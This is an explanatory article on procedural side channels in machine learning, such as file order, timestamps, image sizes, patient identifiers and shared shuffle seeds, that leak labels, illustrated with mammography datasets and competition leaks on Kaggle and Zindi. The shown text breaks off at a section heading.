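# Procedural side channels that leak labels in machine-learning training and evaluation

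## What a procedural side channel is

A procedural side channel is a trace of how people collected, stored, ordered, batched or presented data, and it reveals the answer a machine-learning model is supposed to work out. That answer is called the label, or target, such as "malignant" or "benign" for a mammogram or "C" for a multiple-choice question. Developers train a model on labeled examples, test it on examples held back from training, and use the test score to estimate how well it will do on new cases. The estimate fails if the model can get the label without working it out. *Label leakage through file headers* (Toufah, Saad and El Hafidi, 2026) gives the width of an image file, the sharpness left by an export step and the position of a record in a list as examples from medical imaging. A model that picks up one of these can score very well without learning anything about disease.

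Side channels belong to a larger family of errors called leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, gathered 22 papers that document errors in machine-learning work across 17 scientific fields. All 22 reported leakage, and the errors affected 294 studies in total. That count covers every kind of leakage, including plain mistakes such as testing a model on its own training data. When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the leaks in published models that predict civil wars, the complex models no longer outperformed logistic regression, a simple, decades-old statistical method.

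### Leakage and legitimate information

Leakage is usually defined, following Kaufman and colleagues' *Leakage in data mining* (2012), as the introduction of information about the target that "should not be legitimately available to mine from". What counts as legitimate depends on what the model is for. *Medical Data Mining* (Rosset, Perlich and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of a model that predicts sickness from missed work days. The model will look accurate because sick people miss work, but the absences come after the illness, so nobody will have them when the prediction is due.

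For predictions about the future, Rosset and colleagues propose that a model may use anything known by the time it has to predict, but nothing recorded or updated later. This rule is hard to follow. Their team wanted to predict which companies would buy certain IBM products, using information up to a cut-off such as the end of 2006. They added text from the companies' websites, which were available only in their current form. Some of the sites mentioned Websphere, an IBM product, presumably because the company had already bought it. The team deleted the obvious product names by hand but conceded that subtler clues might remain.

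Information is legitimate if the model may properly use it, even if it does not cause the outcome. Deciding what is proper requires a judgement about the task, so Kapoor and Narayanan decline to subdivide illegitimate inputs and ask researchers to justify each input from knowledge of the field. Apicella, Isgrò and Prevete (2024) point out in *Don't Push the Button!* that the learning setting matters too. Letting a model see the test cases without their labels during training may be valid if it only ever has to label that fixed, known set, but would be a leak if it must handle new cases.

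Leakage is the use of information about the label that would not be available, *or should not count*, when the model is used for its purpose. The phrase "or should not count" is needed for the definition to cover tests as well as predictions. For example, anyone taking a multiple-choice exam can see which option is third, but using its position to choose an answer should not earn marks, because the exam is meant to measure knowledge.

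### Three conditions for a harmful leak

Each record has three parts. The content, *x*, is what the model should learn from, such as the pixels of a scan or the words of a question. The label is *y*. The procedural metadata, *m*, consists of facts about how people or software handled the record: its file size, name, timestamp, identifier, place in a list, or the other records in its batch. A procedural side channel does harm when three conditions hold at once.

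1. There is an association between *m* and *y*. In the dataset, knowing *m* changes the probability of the label, so that P(*y* | *m*) differs from P(*y*).
2. *m* reaches the model, either directly as an input or through traces in *x*.
3. The association will not hold in real use.

Suppose an archive holds 200 files, 100 positive and 100 negative, and a technician processed all the positives first. Files 1 to 100 are then positive and files 101 to 200 negative. A rule could score these files without opening them by giving earlier files higher scores.

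The standard measure for such a rule is the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the rule scores a random positive example above a random negative one, with ties counting half. The archive contains 100 × 100 = 10,000 pairs of one positive and one negative file. In every pair, the positive file comes earlier and gets the higher score, so the rule has a perfect AUC of 1.0. If someone shuffles and renumbers the files, each pair is equally likely to be in either order. The rule then ranks about 5,000 pairs correctly, for an AUC of about 0.5, which is chance level.

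A single shuffle will rarely give an AUC of exactly 0.5. With 100 files in each class, the AUC varies with a standard deviation of about 0.04, so roughly 19 shuffles in 20 land between 0.42 and 0.58. An AUC of 0.55 from an archive this small is therefore weak evidence of a side channel. An AUC far below 0.5 is as strong evidence as one far above it. If the technician had processed the negatives first, the same rule would score 0, and reversing the rule would give 1.0 again. AUC is also more informative than accuracy when one label is rare. If 1 file in 100 is positive, a rule that always predicts "negative" has 99% accuracy but an AUC of 0.5.

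Holding back test files does not expose the problem, because if the 200 unshuffled files are split at random into a training half and a test half, the positives still come first in both. Perlich, Melville and colleagues (2008) warned in *Breast Cancer Identification* that leaked information can predict very well on held-out data from the same study and still be of little use elsewhere. Replication is no safeguard either, because other teams who download the archive will get the same high score. It helps to use a control classifier, a simple model given only information that should not predict the label. The position rule serves as the control classifier here.

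### What happens when a condition fails

A procedural mistake may do little harm if *m* and *y* are not associated. In *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, Sharma (2026) ran 600 paired comparisons on eight datasets, each between a clean pipeline and one with a deliberate mistake. One mistake was to rescale the inputs using the whole dataset, including the test records. This breaks the separation between training and test data but uses no labels, and it changed the AUC by −0.01 percentage points on average. Another mistake was to replace each category in a column with the average label of its members, again including the test records. This raised the AUC by 2.42 points, even though Sharma had generated the categories at random and they held no real information.

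The size of that second effect depended on how much of its own label each record got back. For logistic regression, the gain was 5.87 points when a category had about two members and 0.61 when it had fifty. These gains are small compared with the jump from 0.5 to 1.0 in the 200-file archive. Sharma's experiments test one mistake at a time on tables of data. Several of the tables were so easy that a model without the leak already scored close to 1.0 and had little room to gain. Sharma expects real leaks to be far larger in some cases.

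Deleting the identifier column is often not enough to keep *m* from the model, because the remaining features can also reveal it. Perlich and colleagues worked with competition data in which the range of a patient's identifier was associated with cancer, probably because the organisers had combined several sources. They tested whether a model could predict the identifier group from the 117 image features alone, using only non-cancerous image regions so that signs of cancer could not help. A logistic model identified two of the four groups with AUCs of 0.865 and 0.75. Any reasonable model could therefore use the images alone to infer, to some extent, a patient's group and its cancer rate.

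Removing the answer from a dataset can itself reveal the answer. Rosset and colleagues describe hospital records from which contest organisers had deleted the codes for pneumonia, the diagnosis to be predicted. Patients who had only pneumonia-related codes were left with blank fields, so blank fields suggested pneumonia. A logistic regression that treated the number of codes as a numeric variable reached an AUC of 0.80. When the researchers treated the number as categorical instead, which let the model handle zero separately, the AUC rose to 0.88. A modeller could easily have made that change and welcomed the improvement without realising that it came from a leak. Rosset and colleagues think the real danger is leaks that a model uses without anyone knowing.

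The condition about real use needs the most thought because it separates a leak from an ordinary predictor. If patients received identifiers in a particular range *because* they had cancer, using the range is a leak. If the range happens to mark a region where cancer is more common, and the model will serve the same regions, Rosset and colleagues consider the information legitimate, though they would rather give the model the region itself. The identifiers are identical in both cases, and the file does not record how they were assigned.

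### Six channels

Six kinds of procedural metadata account for most of what follows.

- Data order leaks the label when someone collects, stores or processes records one label at a time.
- Batch composition leaks it when a model handles several examples together and the rest of the group carries information about each member's label.
- File naming leaks it when names, folders or serial numbers follow the label, or follow a source that goes with the label.
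- Timestamps leak it when the time of recording, saving or publication differs between labels, or shows which outcome had already happened.
- Answer position leaks it when the correct option in a test stands in some places more often than in others.
- Prompt templates, the fixed wording that surrounds each question to a language model, leak it when the wording varies with the answer.

One careless step can create several side channels at once. If a script processes the positive examples first, and numbers and saves its output files as it goes, the files' order, names and timestamps will all leak the label. Shuffling the list afterwards fixes the order but leaves the names and timestamps unchanged.

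### Neighbouring problems

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a special form of leakage with its own name. A contaminated model may have memorised the test's content. Newly written questions solve that problem, but they don't remove a procedural side channel if their writers keep putting the right answer in the same place.

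A shortcut in the content is a misleading cue inside *x* itself, and the standard example is a ruler beside a mole. *Multi-Class CNN for Classification of Multispectral and Autofluorescence Skin Lesion Clinical Images* lists rulers, coloured markers, gel bubbles and doctors' pen marks among the objects visible in a public archive of skin photographs. If dermatologists measure the moles that worry them, a ruler will predict cancer. Renaming and shuffling the photographs doesn't remove this cue, because the ruler is part of the image.

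In computer security, where the term is older, a side channel is a route by which an attacker infers a secret from the unintended side effects of a running system (*Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis*, 2026). For instance, the timing of data packets on a wireless network can reveal something about what a person is typing. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (2018) describes the general form, in which the input is a sensitive variable *X* and the output is an observable variable *Y* that depends on *X*. A procedural side channel has the same structure, with the label as *X* and the metadata as *Y*. However, it needs no attacker, since training favours any cue that improves the fit, and the usual harm is a false measurement rather than a stolen secret.

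These borders are not sharp. *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models* (Nauta, Walsh and colleagues, 2021) reports colour charts in 46% of the benign skin images retrieved from a large archive and in none of the malignant ones. The charts are visible content, but they are there because of a photographer's habit. *Data Leakage*, a page of DataEval's software documentation, describes a similar case in which every video frame includes a display overlay and a model learns to read the overlay instead of the target. A practical way to sort such cases is by remedy. If a change in handling removes the cue and leaves *x* unchanged, the channel is procedural. Nauta and colleagues had to alter the images themselves, by painting over the charts with artificial skin, so their case falls on the content side.

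Procedural side channels also overlap with those studied in security. *You Have Been LaTeXpOsEd* (2025) calls the locations and times stored in photo files "side channels" because they expose private context. The same metadata could reveal a label if the photographs of each class came from a different place. Competition entrants also resemble attackers because, as Sculley and colleagues observe, they will exploit anything that raises their ranking, knowingly or not.

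### Damaged models and inflated scores

A leak in the training data can change what a model learns. Nauta and colleagues trained a standard classifier on the archive with the colour charts and then inserted charts into images of malignant lesions. Misdiagnoses rose significantly because the classifier had learned to treat a chart as partial evidence that a lesion was benign. Such a model needs retraining on repaired data, since correcting its score would not make it safe to use.

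Other leaks affect only the test. A language model that tends to choose the first option will score higher on a test where the correct answer is listed first too often, even though the test played no part in its training. The model is no worse and only its score is wrong, so it is enough to fix the test and score the model again. Apicella and colleagues would call this biased evaluation, and reserve "leakage" for forbidden information that gets into training.

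A cue is hardest to notice when it appears in both the training data and the test data, because a model that relies on it scores well on the test but fails in use. If the cue appears only in the training data, the test score drops, which gives the developer a reason to investigate.

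## Mammography archives whose files reveal the diagnosis

In November 2026, Toufah and colleagues reported how well a model could predict the diagnosis in six public mammography datasets without examining the breast. The three authors work for Qanary, which develops mammography screening software, and were preparing benchmarks to compare quantum with classical machine-learning models. A quick test on one dataset gave a perfect score, so they made the test a routine check. They expected that without it, every model in the benchmark would have scored close to 1.0. Two of them have since applied for a patent on checking input data, which gives them a commercial interest in such checks.

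### Five controls and a limit of 0.60

Each check is a control classifier trained to predict the diagnosis from one kind of information.

- Geometry: the image's width, height, megapixels and aspect ratio, which software can read from the file header without decoding the picture.
- Texture: four statistics of the whole image after resizing, covering fine detail, the spread of brightness and the range of contrast.
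- Batch: the part of the patient identifier that names a sub-collection.
- Identifier order: the serial number in the patient identifier.
- Covariate: one fact about the patient, such as age.

If any of the first four reaches an AUC of 0.60, the team stops and investigates the dataset. This threshold is a screening limit, not a significance test. The team never stops a study because of age, since age can be associated with cancer in the patients themselves.

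All the controls use the same off-the-shelf classifier, a set of decision trees. Toufah and colleagues left it at its default settings so that nobody could accuse them of optimising the check to fail. They also kept all of a patient's images on the same side of each split between training and test data. For the geometry check, reading the headers of 10,229 files took about four minutes, and fitting the classifier to some 2,000 images takes seconds.

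### KAU-BCMD: no image size in common

The King Abdulaziz University Breast Cancer Mammogram Dataset (KAU-BCMD) comes from a hospital centre in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia. Its labels are BI-RADS categories, the scale on which radiologists grade mammograms. Category 1 means that nothing looks abnormal, 4 means suspicious and 5 means highly suggestive of cancer. Toufah and colleagues compared category 1 with categories 4 and 5. Their local copy contained these image sizes:

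| Category | Images | Width × height in pixels (number of images) |
|---|---|---|
| BI-RADS 1 | 1,865 | 2816 × 3584 (1,552); 1284 × 577 (237); 824 × 578 (76) |
| BI-RADS 4 | 102 | 467 × 578 (98); 482 × 578 (4) |
| BI-RADS 5 | 24 | 24 different sizes, one per image |

No positive image has the same dimensions as any negative image. A single cut-off on width separates the classes, and the geometry control scored 1.0000. Both classes show the whole breast from the same two standard angles, so the difference can't be explained by the positives being close-ups of lesions. Toufah and colleagues think the two classes were exported or cropped by separate procedures, although they did not see the files being made.

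They then checked a public archive of the dataset on Kaggle, a data-sharing site. The negative images have the same sizes there, but the category 4 images are exactly 800 pixels wider, at 1267 and 1282 pixels. The classes still share no size. The geometry classifier averaged 0.979 over 20 random splits, and it fell short of 1 because all four images that are 1282 pixels wide belong to one patient. Whenever she is in the test set, no training image has that width. A width of 1282 is closer to the negative width of 1284 than to the positive width of 1267, so the classifier ranks her images with the negatives. A lookup table of exact sizes scores 1.0000.

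In the archive, 21 patients have images in both classes. No image size occurs in both classes, so even images of the same patient differ in size between classes. This is hard to explain by differences between patients or clinics, and it suggests that the images were handled differently depending on their class.

### Why resizing did not help

Most image models need inputs of a fixed size, so developers resize everything before training. This removes the geometry channel, and one might expect it to solve the problem. Toufah and colleagues tried three versions of the remedy and ran the controls again:

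| Remedy | Control | AUC, local copy | AUC, public archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resize all images to 224 × 224 | Texture | 0.863 | 0.847 |
| Equalise the shorter side, then resize | Texture | 0.930 | 0.853 |
| Keep only images below 0.5 megapixels | Geometry and texture | 1.000 | 0.980 |

The third remedy failed because the dataset has no negatives that match the category 4 images in size. In the local copy, the smallest negatives have 0.48 megapixels and the category 4 images have 0.27, so image size still revealed the class.

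The first two failed because an image keeps traces of its earlier processing. Reducing a 2816 × 3584 image to 224 × 224 shrinks its width about 13-fold and its height 16-fold, while a 467 × 578 image shrinks only two- to threefold. The resized images have the same dimensions but may differ in sharpness. Toufah and colleagues suggest that resampling cannot remove the differences left by earlier processing, since it can neither restore detail that one set of files has lost nor add the compression traces that the other carries. They did not test this explanation.

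Some of the 0.85 could also reflect anatomy, because texture may vary with breast density. The texture control reached only 0.58 to 0.63 in the Chinese dataset described below, but the comparison is imperfect because the Chinese labels separate benign from malignant tumours, while the Saudi labels separate normal-looking from suspicious breasts.

Two published models scored very well on the Saudi dataset after the same resizing. *MammoViT* (Al Mansour, Alshomrani and colleagues, 2025) reported 97.4% accuracy across four BI-RADS categories. The team generated synthetic examples of the rare categories before splitting off the evaluation data, which is a second weakness because examples closely related to the training data could end up in the evaluation set. *Different BI-RADS breast cancer diagnosis using MobileNetV1 and vision transformer* (Abdelsabour, Elgarayhi and colleagues, 2026) reported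 about 98% average accuracy and an AUC of at least 0.998 for every category.

Abdelsabour and colleagues kept each patient's images together and saw no evidence of data leakage. Keeping patients together is good practice, but it cannot expose a difference in how a whole class of images was exported. Their heatmaps also highlighted masses and calcifications, which they took as a sign that the model relied on medically relevant patterns. But a heatmap shows which parts of an image influence a model's output, and a difference in sharpness is present everywhere in the image, including inside a lesion. Nobody has measured how much of either model's score comes from the leak.

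The same channels exist outside medicine. Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) found in *Fake or JPEG?* that many datasets for detecting AI-generated images have biases in image size and JPEG compression. They showed on the GenImage dataset that detectors learn from both. Removing the biases made the detectors much more robust to compression and significantly changed how well they worked across image generators.

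### CMMD: a prefix that goes with cancer

The Chinese Mammography Database (CMMD) leaks labels through its patient identifiers, which begin with D1 or D2 depending on the patient's group. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2023) describe the two groups in *An Online Mammography Database with Biopsy Confirmed Types*. The D1 group contains patients with benign or malignant tumours. The D2 group is for research on the molecular subtypes of cancer, so they recruited only malignant cases for it. CMMD has no geometry channel, because every image measures 2294 × 1914 pixels.

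In the released label file, 563 of the 1,107 breasts in D1 are malignant (51%), compared with 753 of the 765 in D2 (98%). A rule that scores every D2 breast above every D1 breast would correctly rank about 56% of random pairs of one malignant and one benign breast, because the malignant one is from D2 and the benign one from D1. In about 43% of pairs, both breasts have the same prefix, and these ties count as half. The AUC is therefore 0.5598 + 0.2155 = 0.7753, the value that Toufah and colleagues report.

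Cai and colleagues had described the two groups openly, and the prefix leaks label information only when someone pools them. Toufah and colleagues had pooled them and noticed the problem only because the texture control scored 0.6275, just over the limit. They then found the imbalance and restricted their study to D1, which passed with scores of 0.5000 for geometry and 0.5810 for texture.

Predicting from age alone scored 0.6744 on D1. A model has to beat that score before anyone can conclude that it uses information from the image, although age's predictive value is not a defect in the data.

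### CMMD: a serial number that gives the diagnosis

D1 remained the working dataset until Toufah and colleagues tried one more control. Identifiers in D1 have the form D1-0001, and they gave the classifier only the number after the hyphen. It scored 0.9926 on the test set and an average of 0.9871 over 20 other splits. The reason is visible when the breasts are sorted by serial number and divided into ten equal groups:

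| Tenth of the list | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share malignant | 54% | 36% | 89% | 43% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 100% | 98% |

The file lists patients in long runs with the same diagnosis. Based on the malignant fraction in each tenth of the list, a rule that gave higher serial numbers higher scores would reach an AUC of only about 0.64, because malignant cases are common at both ends. Decision trees do better because they can learn separate intervals of serial numbers. Knowing those fractions is enough for an AUC of about 0.94, and the rest of the trees' performance must come from shorter runs within the mixed tenths. A check that looked only for a steady trend along the list could therefore have missed most of this leak.

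The serial number is not in the image, so a model that receives only pixels cannot read it. The metadata is very strongly associated with the label here, but it must also reach the model to cause a leak. One route is a table of features that includes the identifier or the row number. Another would be an image property that changes along the list. Cai and colleagues collected the images at two hospitals, on machines from two manufacturers, between 2012 and 2016. If the runs of diagnoses coincide with a hospital, a machine or a period, the pixels could carry the same information. Toufah and colleagues did not test this.

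Because of this finding, Saad, Toufah and El Hafidi (2026), in *Quantum kernels on breast data*, withdrew the part of their benchmark that used D1 and reported none of its scores. They could not repair it because they had not archived the original code and feature table. Neither paper shows that any of the benchmark's models had exploited the order.

### A verdict that depends on the statistic

The third dataset to fail was CBIS-DDSM, a collection of American film mammograms that its creators digitised. It comes in two parts, one for calcifications and one for masses, and each has an official split into training and test data. Image size is not a simple giveaway here, since benign and malignant images share 122 sizes. The geometry control nevertheless found an association:

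| Images | AUC, mean of 20 splits | AUC, official split |
|---|---|---|
| Calcifications | 0.688 | 0.563 |
| Masses | 0.635 | 0.588 |
| Both together | 0.654 | 0.618 |

All three rows fail on the averages, but only the combined set, which Toufah and colleagues created themselves, fails on the official splits. They acknowledge that they decided to judge by the average after seeing the results. The average is arguably the better measure, particularly for calcifications, where their incomplete copy held only 37 of the 284 official test images. With so few images, chance alone can easily move an AUC by 0.1. But they could also have chosen the average because it gave a more interesting answer.

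It is also less clear that geometry should be uninformative here, because image size may partly reflect breast size if someone cropped the films to the breast. Toufah and colleagues call the result a failed control rather than a defect of the dataset. Serial numbers were not a problem in CBIS-DDSM, with average scores between 0.48 and 0.54.

The other three datasets passed, but they underwent very few checks. INbreast, a Portuguese collection, scored 0.486 on geometry, and each of its two image sizes occurs in both classes. VinDr-Mammo scored 0.573 on geometry, but Toufah and colleagues had downloaded only 60% of it. M-SYNTH, a set of simulated mammograms, scored 0.507 on texture-like features and 0.500 on metadata. No one ran the texture or serial-number controls on INbreast or VinDr-Mammo, and D1 had passed two controls before it failed the third, so the passes for these two datasets are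 weak evidence.

Before training any model on CMMD, Toufah and colleagues recorded the geometry, texture and age controls and the 0.60 limit in an internal document, which they did not register publicly. They made the prefix a stopping control after finding the imbalance between D1 and D2, and added the serial number after D1 had passed. The first KAU-BCMD result came from an unplanned check. This history matters little for scores of 0.99 or 1.00, which nobody would get by trying a handful of controls on clean data, but it matters more for results near the limit. The two texture scores on CMMD, 0.6275 and 0.5810, each come from a single run, and repeated runs might have put either on the other side of 0.60.

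### Traces of handling in the pixels

Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, tested directly whether a classifier could identify where an image came from. They combined CMMD and CBIS-DDSM with screening images from Newfoundland and Labrador, put all the images through the same cropping and brightness adjustment, and trained a simple classifier to name the source. It was almost always right, with an average AUC of 0.9998. It even separated the two digital collections, which should be harder than telling scanned film from digital images.

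When the team added cancer cases from the outside datasets to the Newfoundland training data, the AUC on Newfoundland test images fell from 0.737 to between 0.620 and 0.644. They argue that the model had learned to recognise the source instead of the disease, since all the negative examples came from Newfoundland. But a model that relied on the source should have done extremely well when they added outside cancers to the test set too, and the scores were only about 0.65. The source can clearly be identified from the pixels, but the evidence that it caused the decline is weaker.

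*Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) provides stronger evidence, from 23,602 hip X-rays collected from a New York hospital system, 3% of which showed a fracture. The image model detected fractures with an AUC of 0.78. Although the team had standardised the size and brightness of every image, the same method identified the scanner model with an AUC of 1.00 and predicted whether a doctor had marked the order as a priority with an AUC of 0.79. Hospital process data, such as the scanner and the order's priority, predicted fractures better than the image did, with an AUC of 0.89, and adding the image brought no improvement.

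To find out what the model relied on, Badgeley and colleagues kept its predictions and changed the test set. They took the 207 test images with fractures and selected a similar number without, choosing images that resembled the fracture cases in other respects. The more respects they matched, the worse the model did:

| How they chose the images without fractures | AUC |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
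| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Matched on all patient variables, including weight, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Matched on patient and hospital-process variables | 0.52 |

The last score is indistinguishable from chance. The model apparently inferred fractures from who the patient was and how the hospital handled the case. Only part of this is a procedural side channel, since age and falls are real risk factors. Matching on age and sex alone, a common precaution, would have revealed almost none of this dependence.

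Whether the hospital-process information is legitimate depends on who uses the prediction. Badgeley and colleagues see no harm in it if the model works on its own. But a radiologist using its prediction who already knows that the order was urgent would count the same evidence twice. They simulated this by combining the image model's output with the patient and hospital data as if the two were independent. The AUC was 0.90, slightly but significantly below the 0.91 of a model trained on all the data together.

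The model's design may have made it more likely to rely on these cues. The team shrank each X-ray to 299 × 299 pixels and summarised it in ten numbers that captured the largest differences between images. This could easily lose a fine fracture line. The scanner was the best predictor of eight of those numbers.

Badgeley and colleagues repeated the matching test on an Australian model by Gale and colleagues, and the model's AUC stayed at 0.99. It had about twice as many training images and a higher share of fractures, and it first cropped each X-ray to the hip joint, keeping it at high resolution. Cropping may have removed cues at the edges of the image. The test was also less demanding because the Australian data recorded fewer variables to match on.

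## Competition data sorted or timestamped by label

In a machine-learning competition, the organisers publish training examples with labels and test examples without them, then rank entrants by how well they predict the hidden labels. Sculley and colleagues, who all worked at the competition platform Kaggle, drew on more than a decade of its contests to describe leaks caused by the order, timing and shuffling of data. They use these cases to argue that competitions are a better way to evaluate models than fixed benchmarks. That conclusion benefits their employer, but they have no obvious reason to exaggerate mistakes made on their own platform.

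### File timestamps

Breakthrough Listen searches radio-telescope recordings for signs of extraterrestrial technology. For its 2021 Kaggle competition, the organisers injected artificial signals into real recordings, and entrants had to work out which recordings contained one. The original files have headers with details such as where the telescope was pointing. Breakthrough Listen said in its task description that it had discarded most of this metadata and was releasing plain arrays of numbers.

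That removed the metadata inside the files but not the timestamps a computer attaches to them. According to Sculley and colleagues, the organisers processed the data in order of label and did not reset the timestamps, so each class had its own range of times. An entrant can sort the training files by time, see where the label changes, and apply the same cut-off to the test files, if the organisers processed both sets in the same runs. Sculley and colleagues give no score but say that competitors found it trivial to make predictions this way.

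A 2013 competition on recognising whale calls had a similar problem. Winter, Eder and colleagues (2021), in *Trusted Artificial Intelligence*, report that one team reached almost 100% accuracy using only the lengths of the audio files, their timestamps and their chronological order. Their account is second-hand, citing a post on the competition's forum. They do not separate the effects of the three cues, so it is unclear how much the timestamps contributed.

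File length and file size are harder to judge than timestamps because they can depend on the content. In *Leakage in files metadata*, Oleg, an entrant in a video-labelling competition on DrivenData, described a classifier that used only each file's size and last-modified time. It scored 0.0618, compared with 0.0906 for always predicting the average class probabilities (lower is better). Another participant replied that size might not be a leak, since videos in which nothing moves compress well and are more likely to be labelled "blank". Oleg agreed, but found that modification time alone also beat the baseline. This was better evidence of a side channel, because a video's modification time does not depend on what it shows.

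### Numerical precision

The Breakthrough Listen data had a second leak, in the values themselves. The organisers had adjusted the injected signals so that their averages and standard deviations matched those of the background, but the code that created the signals used 16-bit numbers (FP16), while the background used 32-bit numbers (FP32). FP32 keeps about seven significant digits and FP16 only about three, so FP16 stores 1.2345678 as 1.234375. The rounding left tiny differences in the average and standard deviation, and Sculley and colleagues say these alone were enough to tell the classes apart.

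Such a small difference can matter if it is large relative to the variation within each class. Suppose the averages of the background arrays are all within 0.0000001 of zero, while the averages of the arrays with injected signals differ from zero by 0.0001. A cut-off at 0.00001 would separate the two classes perfectly, though nobody would see the difference on a plot. Matching the averages may even have made the cue easier to use by removing natural variation that would have hidden it.

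To prevent this, the organisers needed to use the same precision for both classes from the start. Resetting the timestamps would not have helped. Converting the finished files to FP32 would not have helped either, because a rounded number stays rounded in the new format.

### Rows sorted by label

The simplest leak of this kind is a test file sorted by label. In June 2026, the platform Zindi opened a competition to identify aquaculture ponds. The next day, the participant BigZ (2026) pointed out in *Critical Data Leakage* that the first 570 rows of the training file had label 0 and the remaining 393 had label 1. Someone had apparently sorted the whole dataset by label before splitting it. Scoring each test row by its row number gave an AUC of 1.0, and another participant reproduced the finding.

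BigZ checked the order of the test file without seeing its labels. For each feature, BigZ calculated its correlation with the label in the training file and its correlation with the row number in the test file. In a shuffled test file, the two sets of correlations would be unrelated. Here the correlation between them was 0.911, so features associated with label 1 in the training file tended to increase towards the end of the test file.

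In TalkingData's 2018 Kaggle competition, entrants had to predict which clicks on mobile advertisements would lead to an app download. The rows were sorted by time, but among clicks with the same timestamp, the positives came after the negatives, so the row order leaked information about the labels. Sculley and colleagues call this a sorting mistake and do not explain how it happened. Many sorting routines leave tied rows in their existing order, so the table may have been grouped by label before someone sorted it by time.

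In this invented example, the score is a click's place within its second divided by the number of clicks in that second:

| Row | Time | Label | Place within the second | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12:00:01 | 0 | 1 of 3 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 12:00:01 | 0 | 2 of 3 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 12:00:01 | 1 | 3 of 3 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 12:00:02 | 0 | 1 of 2 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 12:00:02 | 0 | 2 of 2 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 12:00:03 | 0 | 1 of 3 | 0.33 |
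| 7 | 12:00:03 | 0 | 2 of 3 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 12:00:03 | 1 | 3 of 3 | 1.00 |

There are 2 × 6 = 12 pairs of one positive and one negative click. Each positive scores higher than five of the negatives and ties with row 5, so the AUC is 11/12, or about 0.92. The AUC is below 1.0 because the order shows which click in a second is most likely to be positive, but not whether that second contains a positive.

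In a long file, the row number alone would have an AUC close to 0.5 because the pattern restarts every second. A check for a steady trend through the file would miss this pattern, as it would with the serial numbers in CMMD. A model could learn the pattern without seeing row numbers, for instance from a feature that counts later clicks in the same second. Shuffling the rows before sorting them by time would have removed the leak.

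### Two shuffles with the same seed

Shuffling can itself create a side channel. Kaggle's 2023 competition Predict AI Model Runtime concerned compilers, which translate programs into instructions for a chip. A compiler can arrange the same program's data in many ways, called configurations, and entrants had to rank these by runtime. Google Research's *Advancements in machine learning for machine learning* reports speedups of up to 32% from choosing the best configuration over the default.

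The data came in five subsets. Four dealt with data layout, and *Graph neural networks with configuration cross-attention for tensor compilers* (2024) describes them as combinations of two groups of programs and two ways of searching for configurations. Sculley and colleagues report that the organisers shuffled two of the five subsets with the same random seed, but do not say which two.

A seed is the starting number for a computer's random-number generator, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. If someone shuffles two lists of equal length with the same routine and seed, the items in third place will move to the same new place in both. In this invented example, both lists originally ran from fastest to slowest:

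| Place after shuffling | Original place in both lists | Runtime in list A (ms) | Runtime in list B (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 14 | 41 |
| 2 | 5 | 19 | 60 |
| 3 | 1 | 10 | 30 |
| 4 | 4 | 17 | 52 |
| 5 | 2 | 12 | 36 |

A team with a good model for list A can predict that the fastest item is in place 3, followed by places 5, 1, 4 and 2. The same ranking is correct for list B, so the team can reuse it without looking at B's programs. With different seeds, the copied ranking would get only about half of the pairs right on average.

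The shared seed causes a leak only if the original orders of the two lists are related. Sculley and colleagues do not describe those orders, but the orders must have been related, because teams improved their scores by applying one subset's ordering to the other. Checking each subset separately would not have revealed the problem, since an item's position in a single shuffled list does not predict its runtime.

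### KDD Cup 2008: patient identifiers

The KDD Cup is a long-running data-mining competition. In 2008 the task was to detect breast cancer from 117 numerical features of suspicious spots on mammograms. Perlich and colleagues won partly because they plotted the data against the patients' identifiers, which should have been arbitrary. The 1,712 training patients fell into four groups:

| Identifier range | Patients | Share with cancer |
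|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20,000 | 254 | 36% |
| 100,000 to 500,000 | 414 | 1% |
| 4,000,000 to 4,870,000 | 21 | 86% |
| Above 4,870,000 | 1,023 | 0% |

Ranking patients by the cancer rate of their group would give an AUC of about 0.95 on these figures. Perlich and colleagues chose the group boundaries after seeing the labels, which inflates the AUC, but the pattern also held in the test data. The organisers later explained that they had combined data from different periods to get more cancer cases.

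The competition's first task was to rank the suspicious spots. The score was the average share of cancer patients found over a narrow range of false-alarm rates, scaled so that a perfect score was 0.1. On the team's own test split, adding the identifier group raised a linear model's score from 0.0834 to 0.0882, equivalent to raising the share of cancer patients found from 83% to 88%. Other improvements brought the score to 0.0930. In the competition, the team scored 0.0933, and Rosset and colleagues give the runner-up's score as 0.089. The identifier's contribution was about as large as the winning margin, though the two figures come from different test sets and the runner-up may also have used the identifiers.

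The identifiers mattered much more in the second task, which was to list as many healthy patients as possible without including anyone who had cancer. On the training data, models without the identifiers typically included a patient with cancer within the first 200 or so, while models with them got to around 1,100 patients before doing so. The team submitted 1,020 patients and won by a wide margin, which Perlich and colleagues attribute to the leak.

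### Why competitions expose leaks

Competition entrants benefit from finding a leak, whereas researchers who find one in their own data may lose a good result. Many people also work on the same competition data at once. Sculley and colleagues say that thousands of teams may take part and that many care more about recognition for sharing ideas than about prizes. In the year before their paper, the median featured competition on Kaggle drew 1,400 forum messages. When someone gets a perfect score on a public leaderboard, other entrants also ask how they did it.

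These incentives do not guarantee quick disclosure. In Zindi's 2024 competition on mapping agricultural plastic covers, the test identifiers were sequential and revealed the class within each location. A participant reported a perfect score in *Data Leakage in Test set* (2024) nearly five months after the competition opened and six days before it closed. Zindi apologised for "the hopefully last leak of the year" and asked entrants not to exploit it, but after the deadline a participant complained that some apparently had done so. Others may have noticed the leak earlier and kept quiet, since a leak helps an entrant most when nobody else knows about it.

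### Datasets that nobody attacks

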